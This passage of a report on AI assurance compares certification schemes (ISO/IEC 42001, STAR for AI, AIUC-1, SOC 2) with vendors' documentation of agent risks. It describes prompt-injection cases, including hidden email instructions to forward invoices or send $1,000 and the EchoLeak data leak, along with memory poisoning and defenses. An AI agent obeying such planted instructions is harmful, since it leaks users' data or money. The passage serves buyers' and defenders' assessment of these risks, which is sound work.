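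Microsoft also holds, or has held, an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate. In November 2025, the Cloud Security Alliance (2025), a non-profit industry group, named Microsoft and the customer service company Zendesk as the first organizations to reach Level 2 of its AI program. At the time, Level 2 required the certificate, according to the group's *Understanding STAR for AI Level 2*.

### STAR for AI adds a public questionnaire

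The alliance's program, STAR for AI, is based on the AI Controls Matrix, a list of security and governance measures. The June 2026 version has 247 control objectives in 18 domains and comes with a questionnaire of 320 questions, according to Virtualization Review's *Cloud Security AI Controls Matrix Turns AI Governance into Assessment Framework* (2026). A vendor uses the questionnaire to explain how its AI service implements the controls.

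At Level 1, the vendor assesses itself and can also submit its answers to an automated grader called Valid-AI-ted to earn a badge. When the alliance introduced this grader in 2025 for an older questionnaire on cloud services, it sent the detailed scores privately to the vendor, according to Security Today's *Cloud Security Alliance Brings AI-Assisted Auditing to Cloud Computing* (2025). Members of the alliance could resubmit without limit, and other vendors up to ten times. Resubmission may well lead to fuller answers, but the grader assesses only the written answers, not the product, so a vendor could pass by improving only its answers.

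Level 2 adds an outside auditor. Vendors can now build on an ISO/IEC 27001 certificate, an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate, both, or a SOC 2 report, as long as their questionnaire has also gone through the automated grader. In *Demonstrate Trusted AI Security with STAR for AI*, the Cloud Security Alliance explains that an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate shows that a management system exists, while its own matrix adds evidence that an assessor has looked at specific controls. This brings the audit closer to the product, but an auditor can confirm that a filter for hostile text is in place without measuring how much hostile text gets through.

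The program's main advantage for outsiders is its public registry, which, according to the alliance's *Security, Trust, Assurance & Risk (STAR) Program*, contains each vendor's level, badges and submitted documents. Outside researchers can therefore compare vendors' answers to the same questions, which they cannot do with a SOC 2 report behind a login.

Readers need to check the level of a registry entry. OpenAI's entry is a self-assessment at Level 1 of the older cloud program, although OpenAI writes that its business products "have been evaluated by" the registry.

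### AIUC-1 includes tests of the agent

The AIUC-1 standard comes closest to certifying AI behavior. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), a venture-backed startup, launched it in 2025. AIUC reproduced the whole standard in its *Response to Consultation*, a July 2026 filing with the Financial Stability Board, an international body that monitors the financial system. The standard's July 15, 2026 release has 51 active requirements, some of them optional.

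| Domain | Requirements | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Data and privacy | 8 | Limit an agent's access to data according to its task |
| Security | 10 | Have outsiders test resistance to prompt injection |
| Safety | 12 | Prevent harmful outputs, such as deception |
| Reliability | 4 | Restrict unsafe use of connected tools |
| Accountability | 15 | Keep logs of what the agent does |
| Society | 2 | Prevent help with cyberattacks or weapons of mass destruction |

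The Cloud Security Alliance describes four steps in certification. First, AIUC and the vendor agree on which agent to certify. AIUC then helps the vendor fix any gaps. Next, AIUC runs simulated attacks on the agent in production to find problems such as data leaks, false statements and harmful use of tools. Finally, an auditor accredited by AIUC examines the evidence that the vendor's controls meet the standard, and AIUC reviews the material and issues the certificate.

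The audit is annual, but six of the requirements call for outside tests at least every quarter. These cover adversarial attacks, harmful outputs, answers outside the agent's intended subject, false statements, tool use, and any other risks in the agent's risk taxonomy. Quarterly testing partly answers the complaint from JPMorganChase's security chief about annual checks, though a vendor can change its model or add connectors several times between tests.

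Certified products include the customer service agents of Ada, which has a *STAR Registry Listing* (2025), and agents that Fieldguide (2026) sells to audit and advisory firms. BlackLine, which makes software for corporate finance departments, earned certification in November (Bramwell, 2026, *BlackLine Achieves AIUC-1 Certification*). Each product is built for a particular kind of work. A general assistant is probably harder to test this way, because someone must decide which of its hundreds of connectors to include and which tasks to try.

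The standard has detailed requirements on hostile content and unauthorized actions but covers misuse much less well. The main evidence on misuse is the model developer's own test results on cyberattacks and on chemical, biological and nuclear weapons. A vendor that builds on another company's model can meet the requirements in both areas by citing that company's results, and does not have to block malicious requests itself. Critics of vendor documentation object to this reliance on the model developer.

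Undue influence on users receives less attention. The tests for harmful outputs include deception and high-risk advice, but no requirement is specifically about memory, and none covers an assistant that uses what it remembers about someone to sway that person.

AIUC advised the Financial Stability Board that banks should reassess an agent whenever its tools, connected systems or memory change. Its own standard is less explicit. It requires vendors to decide which changes need formal approval, and gives as examples a new model, a substantial change to the agent's instructions, new or removed guardrails, a change to how people use the product, and a ten percent shift in test scores. A new connector may count as a change in how people use the product, but the vendor decides whether it does.

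### A hostile email under each scheme

Suppose a company is about to connect its AI assistant to employees' mailboxes. An attacker could send an employee an email with a hidden instruction to forward recent invoices to an outside address. The company wants to know how often the assistant would follow the instruction, and what would prevent it from doing so.

| Scheme | What someone checks | Who checks | What the public can read |
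|---|---|---|---|
| ISO/IEC 42001 | That the vendor has a process for assessing and monitoring AI risks | Accredited certification body | That the vendor is certified, and for what |
| STAR for AI, Level 1 | The vendor's written account of its controls | The vendor, with optional automated grading | The completed questionnaire |
| STAR for AI, Level 2 | Controls from the matrix | Outside auditor | The questionnaire and the level reached |
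| AIUC-1 | The controls, and the agent's response to simulated attacks | Accredited auditor for the controls, AIUC for the attacks | The standard, and the version and date of the certificate |

Several AIUC-1 requirements apply to this email. The vendor must monitor for signs of prompt injection, restrict the agent to approved services, check each tool call (a request the agent makes to connected software) before it runs, and limit the number of calls. AIUC must test whether the agent resists injected instructions and whether it takes unauthorized actions. Human approval for sensitive actions is optional, so the vendor does not have to make the agent ask a person before it forwards the invoices.

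This process produces evidence of how the agent responds to such attacks, but that evidence is not public. Ada's listing in the public registry shows the name of the scheme, the version of the standard (1.0), a date in July 2025 and a general paragraph about AIUC-1. It gives no test results and does not name the model or tools the certificate covers.

A customer who asks may learn much more. The summary of Zeno.FM's *AIUC-1*, a podcast episode with AIUC's co-founder Rajiv Dattani and a representative of the audit firm Schellman, mentions a 100-page audit report. In *What to Make of AIUC-1, a New AI Agent Certification*, the security executive Lenny Zeltser advises buyers to find out which tools, model versions and data flows the auditor covered, and to ask for evidence from the latest quarterly test, since the certificate reflects only the annual audit. If AIUC had typed all its attacks into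 the chat window and sent none by email, for example, a good score would be weak evidence about attacks that arrive through the mailbox.

The published standard partly answers the five questions from the first section. It names the hazard and describes controls, but only for agents in general. The answer to the third question, about measured effects, stays in confidential files. On the fourth, the vendor must evaluate the residual risk of problems it finds before deployment, but this evaluation is also internal. AIUC-1 does best on the fifth, because quarterly tests and an annual audit set fixed dates for reassessment.

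In an example for the Financial Stability Board, AIUC outlined a fuller record for an agent that attempts an unauthorized refund. The record starts with the agent's tool permissions and transaction limits, and an independent tester then tries to make the agent exceed them. A report lists the pass criteria, findings, fixes, retest results, residual risk and conditions for approval. The bank then decides whether the residual risk is acceptable. A vendor that published such a record for its mailbox connector would have written most of a feature risk report.

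### Objections and replies

Zeltser warns that vendors can satisfy some requirements in the safety and society domains with documentation alone. He is right about society, where a vendor may either implement guardrails or document them. His objection is weaker for safety, at least in the July 2026 release, because three of that domain's twelve requirements call for quarterly outside tests. It barely applies to the hostile email, because the requirements on prompt injection and tool use are in other domains and include their own tests.

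He also objects that AIUC-1 does not define "AI agent", so the vendor decides which agent to certify and with which tools and data. In its July filing, AIUC proposed definitions for the Financial Stability Board's glossary and wrote that an assessment should cover the whole system, including its memory, permissions and connected services. But this was advice on how banks should assess agents, and a vendor could still exclude its riskiest connector from the certificate's scope.

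A more serious problem is that vendors choose and pay their auditors, who compete for repeat business. The Journal of Accountancy has reported accountants' warnings that the push for high-volume SOC work may reduce quality and objectivity. AIUC-1 has the same weakness and others. AIUC writes the standard, accredits the auditors, runs the tests, issues the certificates and sells insurance for certified agents. It also helps vendors fix their gaps before it tests them, whereas DQS says that, as a certification body, it does not design or implement the systems it assesses. Zeltser compares the arrangement to credit ratings before the 2008 financial crisis, when companies paid the agencies that rated them.

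AIUC's founders reply that the insurance creates the opposite incentive, because AIUC would lose money if certified agents caused losses. The Zeno.FM summary makes the same argument about insurance through Lloyd's of London, and adds that nobody can turn the tests into a formality because an agent either passes or fails thousands of simulated attacks.

The insurance argument has some force, but its strength depends on what share of each loss falls on AIUC rather than on the insurers behind it. It also applies only to harms that lead to claims, and an employee whose private emails leak may never find out. The tests still require someone to choose the attacks and decide how many failures are acceptable.

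AIUC disclosed its commercial interest to the Financial Stability Board and warned that dependence on a few assurance providers or testing methods can create "correlated false confidence". The warning also applies to AIUC-1. The number of audit firms is growing. Sensiba (2026) announced its full accreditation in November, and the certifier BSI offers an *AIUC Agentic AI Certification*. But more auditors do not make the tests more diverse if AIUC continues to run them all. If its simulated attacks miss a common technique, every certified agent could have the same undetected weakness.

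The results are secret partly by design. AIUC-1 requires vendors to control the release of technical details that could help attackers, and its guidance extends this to performance metrics and system configurations. The guidance also recommends restricting access to records of adversarial tests. Model cards and similar documents are optional. A vendor that wanted to publish a success rate against prompt injection, as OpenAI did for ChatGPT agent, might therefore need special approval under its own certified procedures. AIUC holds that boards, supervisors, business partners and technical staff need different levels of detail. This approach may suit a large bank, but a small business that sees only the badge learns very little from it.

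Vendors can also claim more for the certification than AIUC does. Fieldguide announced that its certification "validates that Fieldguide's AI agents operate safely". Two months later, AIUC told the Financial Stability Board that certification should not imply a guarantee of safety, and that neither certificates nor system cards show by themselves that a customer has configured and controlled a particular use properly. AIUC agrees with those who argue that only the customer knows the context, but it concludes that good instructions are not enough and that someone independent should test the customer's own setup.

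### Governments and the accounting profession

Government work on AI assurance has so far produced mostly guidance and plans. NIST, the US standards agency, publishes a framework for managing AI risk, but Zeltser notes that the framework has no direct certification path. NIST also released a draft profile on AI and cybersecurity in 2025 and has an AI Agent Standards Initiative, which AIUC cites among the sources for its filing. The UK Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* (2025) sets out the government's plans for an independent assurance market. In July 2026, the UN's telecommunications agency began setting up a focus group on keeping agents identifiable and under human control, according to Constantin's *UN’s digital agency launches an initiative to make AI agents trustworthy* (2026).

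The Financial Stability Board's draft practices, published in June 2026, deal more directly with the risks of connectors and memory. By AIUC's account, they cover unauthorized actions, limits on tool access, and memory poisoning, in which an attacker plants false or hostile content in an agent's memory. They also call for examining whether an agent's actions were appropriate, not only whether it reached its goal. The practices are for financial institutions, so they would affect vendors mainly through the questions their bank customers ask.

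In October 2026, the AICPA, the American accountants' body that governs SOC 2, announced a joint assurance certification with AIUC. The certification combines SOC 2 with AIUC-1 (The Professions Cloud, *AICPA's New AI Assurance (SOC 2 + AIUC-1)*, 2026). The two organizations call it the first comprehensive independent review of business risk from AI systems and agents (Bramwell, *AICPA, AIUC Team on AI Assurance Certification*, 2026). The partnership weakens one of Zeltser's objections, that AIUC-1 was a standard only on AIUC's own authority. But the conflict of interest remains as long as AIUC both runs the tests and sells the insurance.

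Later that month, the AICPA also proposed updating the SOC 2 criteria themselves, with comments open until January 15, 2027 (O'Bannon, 2026, *AICPA Proposes Update of SOC 2 Trust Services Criteria*). Many more buyers already ask for a SOC 2 report than for an AIUC-1 certificate, so even a modest SOC 2 requirement on agent behavior could reach more of them than a separate certification.

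## What security audits examine and which products they leave out

The central document in most trust centers is a SOC 2 report, which auditors prepare using criteria that the AICPA wants to update. Whether the report helps a buyer judge a mailbox connector or a memory feature depends on what the auditor examined, which products were in scope and when the audit period ended.

### How a SOC 2 Type 2 examination works

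The vendor's management writes the system description that the auditor examines, so it decides what the audit covers. Under the AICPA's *2017 Trust Services Criteria for Security, Availability, Processing Integrity, Confidentiality, and Privacy* (2020), that system can be a whole company, one division or a single function. A vendor can therefore include its established assistant and leave out a browser it launched last month. The AICPA has separate rules for these descriptions and is seeking comments on a revision of them, according to CPA Practice Advisor's *AICPA Seeks Feedback on Proposed Updates to SOC 2 Description Criteria* (2026).

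Management also chooses which of five categories of criteria the auditor will apply. It can choose one, all five or any combination.

The auditor measures controls against criteria, many of which refer to the company's "objectives". In a SOC 2 examination, these objectives come from the system's requirements and from the company's commitments to customers, for example in contracts and privacy notices. The auditor can therefore examine the controls behind a vendor's promise to delete chats after 30 days, but may have no commitment to test if the vendor has never promised that its assistant will resist hidden instructions. The AICPA also supplies "points of focus", which suggest what a company might consider under each criterion, but nobody has to assess every one.

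The auditor then tests the controls. Suppose one control requires a manager to approve any engineer's access to the servers that store connector credentials. The auditor might sample 40 engineers who gained access during the year and look for each approval. If two approvals are missing, the report lists them as exceptions. Finally, the auditor gives an opinion on whether the controls were suitably designed and worked throughout the period. A few exceptions need not lead to a negative opinion, so a buyer has to read the test results as well as the conclusion.

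These tests distinguish a Type 2 report from a Type 1 report, which includes no description of tests and no opinion on how well the controls worked in practice. For data protection, a Type 2 report provides better evidence than a whitepaper on the third of this reference's five questions, which concerns measured effects, because an outsider has checked the control in use. The auditor checks whether a control operated but does not measure how much risk remains.

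### The five criteria, and the one OpenAI left out

The definitions below follow the AICPA's text. The questions in the last column are illustrations.

| Category | What the controls should achieve | A question it might raise about a mailbox connector |
|---|---|---|
| Security | Protect information and systems against unauthorized access, disclosure and damage | Can an outsider steal the credential that opens the mailbox? |
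| Availability | Keep information and systems available for use | Can the vendor restore the connector after an outage? |
| Processing integrity | Make processing complete, valid, accurate, timely and authorized | Does an approved email go out once, to the right person? |
| Confidentiality | Protect information that the company has designated as confidential | Who at the vendor can read a stored contract? |
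| Privacy | Collect, use, keep, disclose and dispose of personal information in line with the company's objectives | Does the vendor delete personal details when it promised to? |

*Trust Services Criteria (TSCs) for SOC 2 Reports* (Colby, 2023) explains that the AICPA revised its points of focus in 2022 but did not change the criteria. The update the AICPA proposed in October may go further. The audit firm KPMG expects the new criteria to cover emerging technologies such as AI.

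According to OpenAI's trust portal, its 2025 and 2026 reports cover every category except processing integrity, which deals with whether a system does its job "free from error, delay, omission, and unauthorized or inadvertent manipulation". Vendors may choose which categories to include, but this omission matters for connectors that can take write actions, because processing integrity is the category closest to the risk of autonomous action.

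If OpenAI had included it in the audit, the auditor could have tested whether ChatGPT waits for approval when an administrator requires it, or whether an app repeats an action the user approved only once. These are ordinary software checks, and a buyer would benefit from seeing the results.

However, the category would not have produced a success rate against prompt injection. Its criteria measure processing against the vendor's own objectives, not a fixed standard of accuracy. It is also unclear whether actions caused by prompt injection count as "authorized", because the assistant uses access that the employee granted. The category also would not cover an assistant that uses its memory of a person to influence her.

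The AICPA defines the security category broadly enough to include controls that prevent or detect "misuse of software" and the improper use of information. If OpenAI's management listed a prompt injection filter among its controls, the auditor could have tested whether the filter was running. Only people with access to the report can find out whether this happened.

### What the ISO certificates add

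ISO/IEC 27001 takes the same approach to information security that ISO/IEC 42001 takes to AI. ISO/IEC 27701 extends this approach to privacy, including how the company decides what personal data it may process. OpenAI's portal also mentions ISO/IEC 27017, which adds controls for cloud services, and ISO/IEC 27018, which adds controls for personal data in public clouds.

An ISO certificate is much less detailed than a SOC 2 report. It states which services the management system supports but does not list tests. A separate document, the statement of applicability, records which of the standard's controls the company has adopted and why it left out others. OpenAI lists one on its portal. From these documents a buyer might learn that OpenAI has a procedure for assessing security risks before it releases a product, but not what the assessment of a particular connector found.

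### Scope varies by product

In July 2026, OpenAI published a table showing which products are in scope for each of its audits. OpenAI defines a product as in scope when the audited controls cover it.

| OpenAI product | SOC 2 Type 2, ISO/IEC 27001 and ISO/IEC 27701 on July 28, 2026 |
|---|---|
| ChatGPT Enterprise, ChatGPT for Education, ChatGPT for Healthcare, ChatGPT for Teachers | In scope for all three |
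| API Platform, Codex | In scope for all three |
| ChatGPT Business, OpenAI Presence (a platform for customer service and internal agents) | In scope for two of the three |
| ChatGPT's consumer plans | Not listed |

Audit coverage of the same feature can therefore differ between accounts. When an employee uses memory in ChatGPT Enterprise, all three audits cover the product. When she uses it on a personal plan, none of the three is listed as applying, although OpenAI's ISO/IEC 42001 management system does extend to consumer products.

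The table has no separate rows for connectors or memory. OpenAI describes ChatGPT Business there as having "apps for company tools", which suggests that it treats connectors as part of the product. If so, general controls such as encryption and restrictions on staff access probably apply to them. But a tick beside ChatGPT Enterprise doesn't establish that the auditor tested anything specific to connectors. On its security page, OpenAI says the auditor evaluated the "infrastructure supporting" its business products, which is a narrower claim than saying it evaluated every feature.

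A general control can also exclude connectors. In 2026, OpenAI let ChatGPT Business users see their active sessions and log out of all of them at once, but this control does not manage connected apps, according to OpenAI's *ChatGPT Business release notes*. An auditor could confirm that it logs people out reliably and still have no evidence about whether a Gmail connection remains active.

OpenAI's pages differ on which products its ISO/IEC 27001 and 27701 certifications cover. The security page lists the API, ChatGPT Enterprise and ChatGPT Edu, while the table also includes Codex and the versions for healthcare and teachers. One page may be out of date, or OpenAI may count the extra products as versions of the first three. A hospital that wants to rely on the certification should check the public certificate.

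### Atlas, a browser outside the audits

In October 2025, OpenAI launched Atlas, a web browser with ChatGPT built in. It combined several of the features this report covers. According to OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT Atlas*, it could keep "browser memories" linked to what the user had viewed, and its agent mode could carry out tasks such as booking appointments. Atlas was generally available to consumers but still in beta for business customers.

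OpenAI's *ChatGPT Atlas for Enterprise* said that Atlas was outside the scope of the company's SOC 2 and ISO attestations, and that existing security and compliance commitments for ChatGPT Enterprise did not apply to it. The document advised enterprise customers not to use the browser with regulated, confidential or production data. Some browsing data, browser memories and records of agent activity might not follow the customer's normal retention and deletion rules, and administrators could not export Atlas activity through OpenAI's compliance logs.

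Atlas was on by default for ChatGPT Business, but off for ChatGPT Enterprise until an administrator enabled it. Staff at a small company could therefore use an unaudited browser without the company having decided to allow it. The company's main protection depended on someone reading the help page and acting on it.

The page is a good example of admin documentation in one respect, because OpenAI listed eleven areas where coverage was missing or limited and told customers who needed any of them to treat Atlas as out of scope, whereas a SOC 2 report might not mention a product outside its boundary. OpenAI also warned that controls elsewhere in a workspace "do not automatically apply to Atlas". But parts of the page conflict. In the list of gaps, OpenAI wrote that Atlas had no sign-on enforcement of its own and almost no role-based controls. Further down, it answered "Yes" to a question about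 whether administrators could enforce sign-on and role-based controls, explaining that the workspace's existing sign-on settings applied and that roles could govern browser memories.

Agent mode received much less attention. OpenAI advised customers to consult their security team if the agent's behavior created new risks for them, but gave no test results to help the team decide. Nearly all the listed gaps concerned data, access or administration.

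OpenAI no longer supports Atlas. In July 2026 it announced that Atlas would stop working on August 9 and directed users to the ChatGPT desktop app and a Chrome extension, according to OpenAI's *Evolving Atlas into ChatGPT for browser-based agentic work*. Atlas lasted less than ten months, and the compliance table from its final weeks has no row for it, so the audits apparently never covered it.

OpenAI moved Atlas's agent functions to ChatGPT and Codex, which may have helped businesses. The business versions of both products are in the table, and OpenAI's *ChatGPT Enterprise and Edu* help index now lists policies for controlling the in-app browser and how Codex uses websites. The table doesn't show whether the auditor has examined browsing in these products.

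### New features and old audit periods

Even a feature within an audit's scope may have launched after the period the audit covered. OpenAI's 2025 SOC 2 report covered January 1 to June 30, 2025. The next report was to cover the twelve months through June 30, 2026, and OpenAI expected to release it in the third quarter of that year. For at least a year, the latest report available to customers therefore covered a period that ended before several important features existed.

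| Feature | When it appeared | Earliest SOC 2 period that could include it |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT agent, which could use connectors | July 2025 | July 2025 to June 2026 |
| Atlas, with browser memories | October 2025 | None, because OpenAI kept it out of scope |
| More than 700 additional ChatGPT apps | December 2025 to May 2026 | July 2025 to June 2026 |
| ChatGPT Work | July 9, 2026 | The period after June 2026 |

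A company deciding in March 2026 whether to allow ChatGPT agent could read a recent help page or an eight-month-old system card. The newest SOC 2 report covered controls from before the agent's launch. Many of those controls were probably still operating, but the auditor had not yet reported on whether they were.

ChatGPT Work also falls outside the 2026 audit period, which closed nine days before the product launched. PPC Land's *OpenAI kills Atlas browser, folds it into new ChatGPT Work agent* describes it as an agent that gathers information from a person's connected applications and can work on one project for hours. If OpenAI keeps to a twelve-month cycle, the first SOC 2 report on a period that includes ChatGPT Work will not appear before July 2027.

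OpenAI lengthened its audit period from six months to twelve for what it called a "longer, more comprehensive assessment window". An auditor who watches a control for a year can find failures that a shorter test would miss, but customers get new evidence half as often. OpenAI warned them of a "temporary gap" during the change and assured them that the relevant controls continued to operate. The two audit periods turned out to be consecutive, so the audits left no dates uncovered. But until the new report came out, customers had to rely on OpenAI's assurance instead of an auditor's findings.

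A feature launched late in an audit period may also receive little testing. An app launched in May 2026 had been running for at most two months when the period ended, and the auditor's sample may not have included any activity related to it.

### Who can read the results

SOC 2 reports are written for customers and other readers who know enough about a system to interpret the tests. A customer who logs in to OpenAI's portal can check whether the system description mentions connectors and memory and see which exceptions the auditor found, but a journalist or outside researcher usually can't.

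The AICPA also has a public version of SOC 2, called SOC 3. The auditor applies the same criteria and gives an opinion on whether the controls worked, but the AICPA specifies that the report omits the detailed tests and their results. This makes it much less useful for finding a weakness. OpenAI's list of accreditations does not include a SOC 3 report. Members of the public can get the results of any SOC 2 tests only from someone with access to them.

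### Whether certificates predict good conduct

There is little direct evidence on whether companies that pass security audits are also more careful about how their AI behaves. The link is plausible, and a buyer might still treat a certificate as an indirect signal of that care, but the best-known study of an earlier kind of trust certificate found the opposite pattern.

Edelman (2009), in *Adverse Selection in Online “Trust” Certifications*, examined privacy seals that websites displayed to reassure visitors. By his reasoning, a seal should increase a visitor's confidence only if trustworthy sites are more likely to have it than untrustworthy ones:

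P(seal | trustworthy) > P(seal | untrustworthy)

This follows from Bayes' rule, the formula for revising a probability in light of evidence. If both kinds of site are equally likely to have a seal, seeing one gives the visitor no reason to change her mind. If the operators of bad sites are more eager to get one, which economists call adverse selection, the seal should make her more suspicious.

To test it, Edelman compared the seals' membership lists with ratings of about half a million popular websites from the company SiteAdvisor. SiteAdvisor's software visited sites automatically, gave each web form a fresh email address to see how much junk mail followed, and installed downloads on isolated virtual computers to look for spyware. Of the 924 sites with a seal from TRUSTe, the best-known certifier, 5.4% were untrustworthy by this measure, compared with 2.5% of sites without the seal. The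 difference remained significant when he accounted for popularity and when he looked only at sites with web forms or downloads, which had more ways to fail.

BBBOnLine, a stricter seal, did better. It examined applicants in more detail, whereas TRUSTe relied mainly on what they reported about themselves. Only three of the 287 sites with the BBBOnLine seal, or about 1%, were untrustworthy. That number is too small to show that the seal identified better sites, and its advantage was not statistically significant, but there was no clear sign of adverse selection. The stricter review also led to a backlog of applicants, and BBBOnLine eventually closed the program to new ones.

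TRUSTe disputed an early version of the findings, arguing that SiteAdvisor was not an authority on privacy and sometimes wrongly rated sites as untrustworthy. It also said that one of four sites Edelman had criticized was on its customer list only because of a database error, and that two others were no longer in its program. The objection about privacy has some merit, because TRUSTe's rules put no limits on spyware or the volume of email. Edelman answered in the paper that visitors took the seal as a general sign of good conduct, whatever its rules were. He also disclosed that he sat on SiteAdvisor's advisory board.

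The study does not show that companies with SOC 2 reports are worse than others, because it is old and a SOC 2 auditor checks far more than TRUSTe did. Its reasoning is more useful than its percentages. Almost every agent in the AI Agent Index from a company outside China had a documented compliance standard. Buyers can hardly use a certificate that nearly every vendor holds to tell careful vendors from careless ones, even if every auditor was honest.

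Some auditors may not have checked companies' controls properly. Delve is a startup whose software helps companies obtain certifications. In March 2026, an anonymous writer, DeepDelver, accused it of fabricating evidence for SOC 2 and ISO/IEC 27001 and sending customers to audit firms that approved reports without real scrutiny, according to IANS's *Delve Allegations Expose Weak Points in Modern Compliance* (2026). In *Delve*, DeepDelver published a leaked spreadsheet and reports, and alleged that the company hosted trust pages listing security measures that customers had never put in place. If that is true, some buyers were reading trust centers that described controls that did not exist.

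Delve denied the allegations. According to Captain Compliance's *The Delve Scandal*, it replied that it provides a platform and does not conduct audits, that customers choose independent accredited auditors, and that templates are standard in the industry. Delve described the material it supplied as a starting point for customers to adapt, not fake evidence. Infinity Compliance reports that Delve later said it had "never signed an audit report". Inc.'s *The Delve Scandal* reports that several clients, including the AI companies Lovable and Wispr Flow, announced they were moving to competitors. Their departure shows a loss of confidence but doesn't prove the allegations.

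Companies with similar systems may reasonably use the same controls and wording, so similar reports are not proof of fraud. Identical risk assessments and tests are harder to explain, and the AICPA was already concerned about them. Journal of Accountancy's *AICPA guides peer reviewers to address SOC 2 risks* explains that, under the AICPA's guidance, an accounting firm's engagements do not conform to professional standards if they have the same risk assessments, sample sizes and procedures because the firm did not respond to each client's circumstances. Carl Mayes, the AICPA's vice president for ethics and firm quality, said that some firms were "leaning too heavily on third-party SOC platforms".

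In May 2026, the AICPA advised accountants who review other firms' work that examining a single SOC 2 file is often not enough to reveal problems. If they see warning signs, such as implausibly short timelines, they should consider comparing several engagements, often about five, with one another and with the previous year's reports. From June, AICPA staff planned to contact the leaders of these reviews early to help them choose which engagements to examine. A buyer with only one vendor's report cannot make this comparison, but she can ask which firm signed the report and how long the work took, and check whether the tests refer to features the vendor actually sells.

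## What connector and agent documents say about misuse, manipulation and autonomous action

Even an honest SOC 2 report mostly covers the controls behind a product, so a buyer who wants to know what an assistant might do with an employee's mailbox usually has to rely on what the vendor has written about the feature. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft all publish such material for business customers. Nearly all of it covers data protection in detail, but its coverage of other risks ranges from none to a full explanation of how an attack works.

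### Instructions hidden in content

The clearest explanation of prompt injection is in Anthropic's *Use Claude Cowork safely*, a help page about an agent that works with a person's files, browser and apps. According to Anthropic, an attack can succeed only if Claude reads something from outside the sources the user trusts and is able to take an action that would harm the user. In Anthropic's example, a user asks for a summary of her email, and one message contains an instruction to transfer $1,000 to an attacker's account. The attack becomes harder if Claude can't read strangers' messages or can't make payments.

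An administrator can apply this test to any connector. A mailbox meets the first condition if strangers can write to it, so the risk depends largely on what else the assistant can do. Cowork runs its tasks in an isolated environment on Anthropic's servers, which protects the user's computer from the code the agent runs. Anthropic says this isolation doesn't limit what Claude can read or do through the apps the user has connected.

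Anthropic's defenses include training, software that scans incoming content for hidden instructions and, in one mode, a safety check before each action. Anthropic warns that "the chances of an attack are still non-zero", but gives no figure. In its much less detailed terms for connectors, Anthropic explains how it stores access credentials and tells users of custom connectors to watch for unexpected behavior, but does not mention prompt injection, a well-known way to attack connectors.

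OpenAI describes its defenses in more detail in its app whitepaper. It trains its models to prioritize its own and developers' instructions over text in a document, using training examples that include disguised malicious instructions. Outside the model, it blocks links to untrusted destinations, asks users to approve consequential actions and monitors apps for unusual activity. It also keeps access credentials out of the model's input, so a hidden instruction has little chance of extracting them. This is more reliable than a filter because it doesn't require recognizing an attack, but it protects only the credentials, not the emails they give access to.

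OpenAI is more open elsewhere about the limits of its defenses. *Elevated Risk labels* says that some network-related features bring risks, especially prompt injection, that the industry's safeguards do not yet fully address. *Introducing Lockdown Mode and Elevated Risk labels in ChatGPT* describes prompt injection as an emerging risk that has become especially important. The whitepaper, which security teams are more likely to study, has no comparable admission.

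OpenAI's overview of workspace agents never uses the term "prompt injection", although these agents can read files, connected apps and Slack messages and can act on a schedule. The overview refers readers to the app whitepaper for more on connected apps, but the June 2026 version of that whitepaper doesn't cover agents that run unattended. OpenAI removed the whitepaper's old section on apps in agents in that revision because its products were moving toward workspace agents. Neither document explains what a hidden instruction might do to an unattended agent.

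Google's main document for security teams, the *Privacy, Security, Data Governance, & Compliance White Paper* (2025), covers Gemini in Workspace, the assistant in Gmail, Docs and Google's other office software. Google compares prompt injection to phishing because both often rely on deception. It checks for malicious instructions in files and emails, attempts to bypass the model's safety training, and dangerous links. To test these defenses, Google uses software that searches for the strongest attacks it can generate and plants them in emails and documents.

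Google reports that its layers of defense stop "the majority of prompt injection attacks", which could mean 51% or 99%. In the same paper, it says it blocks more than 99.9% of spam, phishing attempts and malware, so it is willing to publish success rates for some mailbox defenses.

Google's web pages have less on the subject. Its Privacy Hub, updated in October 2026, answers more than 40 questions, only one of them about malicious content and prompt injection. There, Google says that Gemini checks for threats before it performs an action, and excludes the content or blocks the action if it finds one. On a separate page for administrators, Google warns that hidden prompts may contain instructions for an assistant to share personal information or carry out unauthorized tasks. It also lists the notices that users see when Gemini blocks something. Google invites feedback about mistakes, but it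 doesn't discuss on either page what could happen if Gemini fails to recognize an attack.

Microsoft's equivalent product is Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant for Outlook, Word, Teams and other office software. In its security guidance, Microsoft describes automated detectors for hidden instructions, human approval for actions such as sending an email, and the removal of unnecessary channels through which data could leave. It adds that an attacker can reach only what the user can already open. This limits the damage, but not by much if the user has access to a lot of sensitive data, as a finance director might.

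An attack called EchoLeak worked within that limit. According to Microsoft, which has fixed the flaw, a carefully written email could silently contaminate the text Copilot received and, in certain conditions, leak limited data that the victim was allowed to see. An account of how the attack got past the existing defenses would help a buyer judge them. Microsoft does not mention EchoLeak in its security guidance, which is undated and may be older than the attack, or in its February 2026 application card for Copilot, which is meant to explain how the product works and what its limits are.

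### Why "non-zero" is too little

Suppose p is the chance that one hostile email makes an assistant do something harmful, and a company receives n such emails. The chance that any one of them fails is 1 − p. If the outcomes are independent, the chance that all of them fail is (1 − p)^n, so the chance that at least one succeeds is:

1 − (1 − p)^n

| Chance that one hostile email succeeds | 100 emails | 1,000 emails | 10,000 emails |
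|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | 1% | 10% | 63% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 10% | 63% | over 99.9% |
| 1 in 100 | 63% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |

Every value in the table is "non-zero". A company with 500 employees would receive 1,000 hostile emails a year if each person got two. It would probably get through the year without an incident if one in 10,000 succeeded, but an incident would be more likely than not if one in 1,000 did. The company might reasonably connect its mailboxes at the lower rate and refuse at the higher one, but it can't tell from Anthropic's statement which rate applies.

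Google's "majority" is hardly more informative. If it meant that the defenses stopped just over half of attacks and the rest succeeded, an attacker who made ten attempts would have about a 99.9% chance of succeeding at least once.

The formula assumes that attempts are independent, which is unrealistic. If 1,000 emails contain the same hidden sentence and the assistant recognizes it once, it will probably recognize it every time, so the formula overstates the chance of at least one success. But the average number of successes is n × p with or without independence. At one in 1,000, that is still an average of one success per 1,000 emails, although the successes may come in clusters. An attacker who discovers what works can also send more of it, which raises p.

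The calculation bears on the argument that only the customer can judge a connector's risk. A customer can estimate n from its mail filters and knows what a successful attack would cost, but it would struggle to find p, because that would take thousands of realistic attacks on the product. A vendor could run them once for all its customers, and even a rough range for p would rule out much of the table.

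### Actions nobody asked for

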